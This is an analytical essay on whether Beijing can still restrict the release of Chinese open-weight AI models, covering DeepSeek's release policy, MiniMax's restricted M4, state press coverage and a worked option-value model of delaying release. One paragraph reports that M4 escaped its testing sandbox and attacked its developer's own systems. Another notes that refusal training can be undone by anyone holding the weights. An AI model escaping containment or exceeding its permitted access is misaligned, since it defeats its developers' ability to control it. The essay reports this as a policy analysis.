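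DeepSeek promised to publish a model card, a short document describing the model, with every release. According to 程, DeepSeek will use the card to confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, list the risk areas it covered, and summarise the results and the reasons for the release. Outside researchers can then test the published weights and look for mistakes in the assessment. If they find a serious one, DeepSeek can correct its next assessment, but it can't recall the model.

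The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when it thinks this necessary, but none of the reports mentions outsiders having a vote. Several members will come from teams that want the model to succeed. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams testing a model must be independent of those managing its release. That should make it harder for the release teams to change an unwelcome result, but the committee can still decide that the result is acceptable.

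The committee that applies the policy also reviews major changes to it, so its members could help loosen the rules if they became inconvenient, without a regulator's approval. The state's registration system does not provide an adequate outside check, because it mainly collects information about trade.

刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek could face considerable pressure because it has no large cloud business, its reputation depends on openness, and after the announcement many developers worried that it would stop publishing its models. 钛媒体's *梁文锋给DeepSeek设安全红线，开发者还能拿到最强模型吗？* asks whether developers will still get the strongest models.

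DeepSeek could also withhold weights for profit. A model as good as the best closed ones would be worth a lot as a paid service, and the policy would give DeepSeek a respectable reason to keep the weights private. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek was acting out of caution or commercial interest. A published analysis would help, but DeepSeek has promised a public statement only for models it releases.

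By 8 December, when the policy was five days old, nobody had reported a refusal to release a model under it. So far it shows that a Chinese developer can commit in writing to both openness and restraint. The first real test will be a model that DeepSeek badly wants to publish against the advice of its own evaluators.

### What Moonshot and MiniMax left out

Two other Chinese companies have already limited actual models. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data. This limit is part of the weights, so people who download K3.1 Pro can't switch it off as they could a separate filter. But the model may have learned some hacking skills from ordinary programming material. Under rules like DeepSeek's, a company would have to test whether a model trained this way was safe to publish.

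MiniMax limited the release of M4, a model with 2.7 trillion weights that it launched in early December. According to Ma (2026) in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, MiniMax found during testing and training that M4 broke modern, expert-reviewed encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks. The model also found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It combined several flaws to escape from a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened its defences as a result.

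MiniMax restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and plans to offer them to a few approved research institutions in China. This is better evidence of restraint than DeepSeek's policy, because MiniMax withheld some valuable abilities of a model it had already finished.

Ma does not explain how MiniMax restricted the public version, and the method would affect how long the restriction lasted after an open release. If the company only trained the model to refuse certain requests, an attacker with the weights could probably reverse that training. Teaching the model skills it had never learned would take much more work.

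Safety also does not fully explain why MiniMax gave access only to Chinese institutions, since a foreign university could study M4's code-breaking just as responsibly. MiniMax may find domestic partners easier to vet, or it may want to keep a national advantage. Keeping that advantage also seems to have been one of Beijing's aims in its talks with companies that summer.

Other developers have announced similar steps. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make open release safer. American companies were taking precautions at the training stage. According to 刘, Anthropic had just postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. The Chinese measures mostly concern what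 a company publishes, so a developer could follow all of them and still train a very dangerous model, as long as it kept the weights secret. DeepSeek's policy also covers theft and unauthorised release, either of which would be as irreversible as publishing the weights deliberately.

### Approval in the state press

Global Times, a state-run newspaper, presented these limits as responsible conduct. In Ma's article, Liu Wei, a laboratory director at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, described them as "not an abandonment of open sourcing" but as stricter conditions for the most advanced models. Liu also credited Chinese companies with transparency and responsibility.

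Ma overstates what DeepSeek has done by listing it among the companies delaying the release of their weights. The policy only sets conditions for future releases, and no DeepSeek model is known to have been held back under it.

The same article accuses unnamed critics of exaggerating the dangers of open models, "especially those from China". It also objects to a demand by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that any pause in AI development include China. Global Times thus approves of restraint that Chinese companies choose but not of American demands for it, so a Chinese developer that withholds a model will probably be better received at home if it presents the decision as its own.

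State media had spent almost two years celebrating DeepSeek for giving its models away. A company that worried about seeming disloyal if it withheld one can now cite an article in an official newspaper that called such caution responsible. The article does not commit the government to anything, and the editors may simply have wanted to praise Chinese companies.

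## Does endorsement prevent later restraint?

DeepSeek wrote its rules for withholding weights, and MiniMax limited M4, after almost two years of official praise for openness. The praise evidently does not stop companies from holding a model back when they want to. It might still stop the government from holding back a model that a company wants to publish. The argument that it will, or foreclosure argument, has four premises:

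1. Nobody can recall weights after a developer publishes them.
2. Official endorsement encourages companies, users and foreign partners to depend on further releases.
3. Ending the releases would then cost China money and reputation.
4. A model's dangers may become clear only after its release.

By the time Beijing has a good reason to act, it will supposedly be too late to stop a dangerous model, and Beijing would lose too much by withholding later ones. The first claim would hold even if no Chinese official had ever mentioned open source. Endorsement matters mainly to the second, so whether it prevents later restraint depends largely on how much Beijing would lose.

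### Restricting a model that is already public

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how governments and developers handle open weights, repeats the common view that nobody can recall a released model. But people disagree about whether a government could still restrict one effectively.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, doubts that governments can control open weights, because they cannot embargo them as they do equipment or remove them from a network as they do radios. Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, adds that an American ban on downloads might be unlawful, and says this is why Congress has restricted Chinese models only through the government's own purchases. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights.

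An article in Tech Policy Press disagrees, comparing such a ban to gun control, which improves public safety even though some criminals keep their guns. People who wanted an outlawed model would have to find it on a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban could cover all of these companies.

That answer works well for casual users and fairly well for the largest models, which according to Webster can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. It doesn't work against a well-funded group that already has a copy and its own machines. Beijing also has less reach than Washington because the main hosting site and the biggest cloud companies are American. Beijing could remove a model from Chinese sites and clouds, then ask foreigners to do the same.

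Officials can stop a model much more easily before release than after, because the developer has the only copies and they know where its offices are. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A developer that has not yet uploaded the file is surely the best of these. Theft would still be a concern, and officials discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology in their talks with companies that summer, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

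### Who depends on the next release

Some Chinese companies now make money from releasing open models. Sharma cites reports that Moonshot's income from paid access tripled after it released Kimi K3. Local governments benefit too. Singer and Sheehan point out that no province could afford to train its own leading model, but adapting a free one costs a fraction as much.

China's foreign partners are a newer group. An Atlantic Council article reports that 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech there. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Diplomacy probably explains these partnerships more than it explains the model releases.

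Sharma compares this to the way China sold telephone networks. State banks lent poorer countries the money to buy Chinese equipment, which became very hard to replace. Even the United States struggled to remove it from rural networks. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion for the work, but approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the removal was still unfinished six years later.

Dependence on Chinese AI is much shallower so far. Sharma thinks a ministry that uses a Chinese model could retrain on an American one within months, and developers of the main regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately use both American and Chinese base models. Such users still need China for the next, better model.

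A supplier gains power over customers who need its next product, which complicates the argument that endorsement prevents later restraint. Beijing could use that power by withholding a model or threatening to, but if it did so often, customers would go elsewhere. They would probably forgive Beijing more easily for withholding one model for a stated safety reason than for suddenly ending all releases without explanation.

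### The price of stopping

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking ability. It had lifted the controls by 9 July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank.

The damage to trust lasted longer. An article in Lawfare, an American journal on law and security, describes it as hard to repair. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised a new model as free of "the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open weights to customers who wanted to control their own fate. A Brookings article criticised the embargo for labelling allies as adversaries.

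So restraint can have serious downsides. But Washington imposed these controls even though its official policy was to spread American AI around the world. That policy may have helped to end them so soon. If endorsement has the same effect in China, Beijing might stop a release and then allow it a few weeks later.

Withholding weights would also be less disruptive than Washington's action, which cut foreign customers off from a service they were already using. People who run Kimi K3 would keep it if Beijing blocked the release of its successor's weights. Moonshot could also still sell them access to the new model as a hosted service, because the draft export catalogue does not control hosted access.

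China has cracked down on favoured industries before. Between 2017 and early 2020, in Singer and Sheehan's account, the state promoted technology companies with subsidies, research parks and very little regulation. The crackdown that followed extended well beyond Jack Ma's company Ant. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed its shares in America, and wrecked a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars.

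These cases are strong evidence that Beijing can reverse itself at great cost, but weaker evidence that it would do so over a dangerous model. Singer and Sheehan note that the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, which made the crackdown seem affordable, and that officials eased it once growth slowed. The Party also already disliked the targeted companies' conduct or influence. With a dangerous model, officials might have to give up income to prevent a harm that has never happened.

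A shift away from open models could easily fit the official slogans. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, written shortly after Xi's speech, points out that "open source and openness" is broad enough to remain in use without open models. Xinhua had applied the phrase to AI chip design in March. The chair's statement from a high-level meeting at the Shanghai conference called on governments to build an open-source ecosystem but also to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property. In 2025, Z.AI co-founder Tang Jie wrote in *People's Daily* that the industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs".

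The Strategist also reports the view of Matt Sheehan, who thinks openness has too many political advantages for the Party to abandon it. This is a good reason to doubt that Beijing will end open releases altogether, but a much weaker reason to expect it to allow every release, since the Party would keep most of those advantages if one model were withheld.

American policy could further reduce what Beijing would lose by withholding its next model. Uren (2026) wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that Washington was almost certain to put some Chinese technology companies on its Entity List, which restricts trade with them. Sharma reports that Washington was also considering making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If American companies stop using these models, Beijing will have less business to lose, though it may then care more about its reputation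 everywhere else.

### Deciding before the danger is clear

Officials will often have to decide on a model's release without knowing whether it is dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, some judgements will be wrong, and that a model released by mistake will spread worldwide.

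Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s. The classic treatment is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In the simplest case, someone owns wild land and can develop it this year, next year or never. The owner will know more next year about what the land is worth wild. An owner who preserves the land this year can still choose either option next year, but development is permanent.

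The advantage of being able to choose later is called option value, or quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it in a form equivalent to

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

D and P are next year's benefits from developing and preserving, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the benefit an owner can expect if they learn the facts before choosing. The second is the benefit they can expect if they have to choose now, knowing only the averages. The difference is never negative, because learning the facts first never makes an owner worse off on average, even one who does not mind risk.

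Publishing weights is like developing the land. The numbers in the following example are purely illustrative. Over two years, an open release is worth 10 a year to China and hosted access is worth 6. The model proves dangerous with probability p, and an open release then causes a loss of L. If the developer releases the weights now, the expected result is

20 − pL.

Suppose instead that the developer offers only hosted access for the first year, finds out whether the model is dangerous, and releases the weights only if it is safe. The first year brings 6. The second brings 10 if the model is safe and 6 if it isn't, so the expected result is

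6 + 10(1 − p) + 6p = 16 − 4p.

Waiting is better when L is greater than 4 + 4/p.

| Chance of danger (p) | Loss (L) | Release now | Host for a year first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 18 | 15.96 | Release now |
| 5% | 84 | 15.8 | 15.8 | Equal |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 15.8 | Host first |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 15.96 | Host first |

If p is 5% and L is 200, a developer that had to decide for both years in advance would keep the model hosted throughout and earn 12. If it could learn first, it would earn 15.8, so the option value is 3.8.

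The example assumes that a year of hosting reveals every danger and that hosted access does no harm. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, stresses that delay has no value if nothing is learned from it. Suppose testers catch only some dangerous models and the developer releases the rest after a year. With p at 5% and L at 200, testers would have to catch about 41% of the dangerous ones to justify the wait.

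A shorter delay is easier to justify. In the example, one month of hosting loses only a third of a point, so it would be worthwhile even if the tests caught one dangerous model in 25. Even the 11 or 12 days that Moonshot leaves before publishing weights would be long enough for some tests.

Acting and waiting can both cause irreversible losses. In the OECD's example of climate change, money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but some of the warming that happens during a delay is also irreversible. If developers abroad switched to another country's open models while China waited, China might never win them back. Some Chinese officials would take this risk seriously. According to Singer and Sheehan, a common phrase in Party circles is that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

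Endorsement adds another disadvantage to waiting, since officials would have to disappoint partners and explain themselves. At 5% and 200, hosting first is better by 5.8, so the added disadvantage would change the decision only if it exceeded that amount, which equals about seven months of the benefits of open release.

If tests have already shown that the model is dangerous, the extra cost would have to exceed 196, or almost twenty years of those benefits. So endorsement is most likely to affect the decision when the evidence is ambiguous. It could also affect how officials judge that evidence, because those who have spent two years praising open models may be slow to believe that one is dangerous.

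### Why Beijing has not intervened

Webster thinks Beijing can stop a release but has not yet seen a risk it considers unacceptable. He considers four explanations for its inaction, drawing on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts.

Webster doubts that the Party will fear dissidents using open models against it, though many people have expected it to. Anyone trying to reach a large audience in China has to get past identity checks and surveillance, and Chinese models already have some political limits in their weights. Users could train those limits away, but to reach an audience they would still need platforms that can identify them.

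Hacking is a more plausible reason to intervene. Webster thinks it could eventually persuade officials, but that China already considers itself very vulnerable to American spying and sabotage, so a better hacking model may not seem like a new kind of problem. He also points out that skilled people with a lot of computing power found the flaws that made Mythos famous, so a criminal with the same model might achieve much less.

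That second point is becoming weaker, because the attack tools that British officials described in November already supply some of the skill, and attackers run cheap models with them. Chinese officials may also care about blame. Webster compares the possible reaction to a disaster caused by a Chinese model with the blame directed at China over Covid. In the example, damage abroad might add little to Beijing's estimate of L until other countries began to blame China for it.

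For biological and chemical weapons, he thinks a demonstration, ideally in a laboratory, could get leaders' attention. Even then, they might not prohibit open releases. They could instead require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or train models to refuse. Filtering the data might work fairly well, but refusals are a poor substitute for withholding weights.

His last explanation is that China is a fast follower. If American companies meet the extraordinary dangers first, Chinese officials can watch what happens, then block an upcoming release or require a specific fix before allowing it. In the example, this lowers p, the chance that a model proves dangerous. If similar American models have already been released without disaster, p might be 1% instead of 5%, and with L at 200 it would then be right to release the model immediately.

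Mythos is good evidence for this view. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and limited it to selected American organisations. By June, Chinese officials were responding to this public warning by discussing controls with their own companies, before any Chinese company was known to have published an equivalent model.

Beijing may not always learn of dangerous abilities from the leading American companies, which have stronger models than they release and decide how much to say about them. MiniMax discovered M4's code-breaking in its own tests, so Chinese developers will sometimes have to recognise a danger themselves.

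The warning time may also be short, because open models trail closed ones by only a few months. The commerce ministry's talks began in June and had not produced a final catalogue by late October. An informal instruction to a company could be much quicker, but someone would first have to decide that the foreign evidence applied to the Chinese model.

Some dangers may not appear in American closed models. Their developers mostly see what customers do through a hosted service with filters running, and may never see what a criminal could make by retraining the weights without limits. A danger that appears only in altered copies would probably emerge first in an open model, and the best open models are Chinese, so China would probably encounter it before the United States.

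American experience therefore probably lowers p, but unevenly. If the loss is very large, the reduction might not be enough to make immediate release the better choice. With L at 1,000, p would have to be below about 0.4%.

### Forecasts of a clampdown

On 8 July 2026, a day after Reuters revealed the ministry's talks, Shen (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that analysts thought a regulatory response could be coming. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, said that as the risks of open models approached those of Mythos, "China may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release. FDD likewise described a government torn between spreading its models and containing their dangers. CNAS expected openness and security to become increasingly hard to reconcile.

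The Strategist predicted that China would keep sharing many kinds of AI technology but become less willing to publish the weights of an exceptionally powerful model. It cited estimates that a Chinese company could be as little as four months from matching Mythos.

The ministries proposed new export controls in October, but there was no clampdown. Moonshot published Kimi K3 later in July and K3.1 Pro in November. In early December, just over four months after The Strategist's article, MiniMax restricted M4 on its own initiative. These events are closest to the mixture The Strategist expected. They do not refute Witzke, who was talking about what China might do once its models became as dangerous as Mythos.

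In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke took the October proposal as a sign that Beijing was allowing the supply of models to continue while making clear that it could cut off that supply. She described the world as "hooked" on these models. If she is right, the proposal may make later restraint easier, because foreign companies now know that the supply could stop. The careful ones will arrange alternatives, which would leave fewer companies to complain if it did.

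Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested to Webster that a major incident could lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases while still allowing others, and Meinhardt and colleagues hold a similar view. This is a plausible way for policy to change, but a bad one if the incident involves an open model, because the dangerous weights will already be public.

Webster warns that people who ask why Beijing hasn't banned open releases are assuming there was good reason to expect a ban. He recalls a professor making a similar point about American scholars who kept asking when China would become a democracy. The warning is fair, though the draft catalogue has since given people better grounds for asking.

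### What Beijing can still do

The foreclosure argument is correct about published models, partly correct about the practice of publishing them, and mostly wrong about the next model.

| Action | Is it still possible? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a published model | No | Copies are already on machines that neither Beijing nor the developer controls |
| End open releases altogether | Yes, but at a higher cost than in early 2025 | Companies would lose income, and China would disappoint foreign partners |
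| Withhold the next dangerous model | Yes | Somebody has to recognise the danger before the developer uploads the weights |

Endorsement has mainly made it harder for Beijing to end open releases altogether, and it could become harder still. Sharma suggests watching whether retrained versions, software tools and trained engineers accumulate around Chinese models faster than users can move to others, and whether Southeast Asian developers stop mixing Chinese and American base models. If both happen, foreign users will find it much harder to switch, and their governments will have more reason to object when Beijing withholds a model they were counting on.
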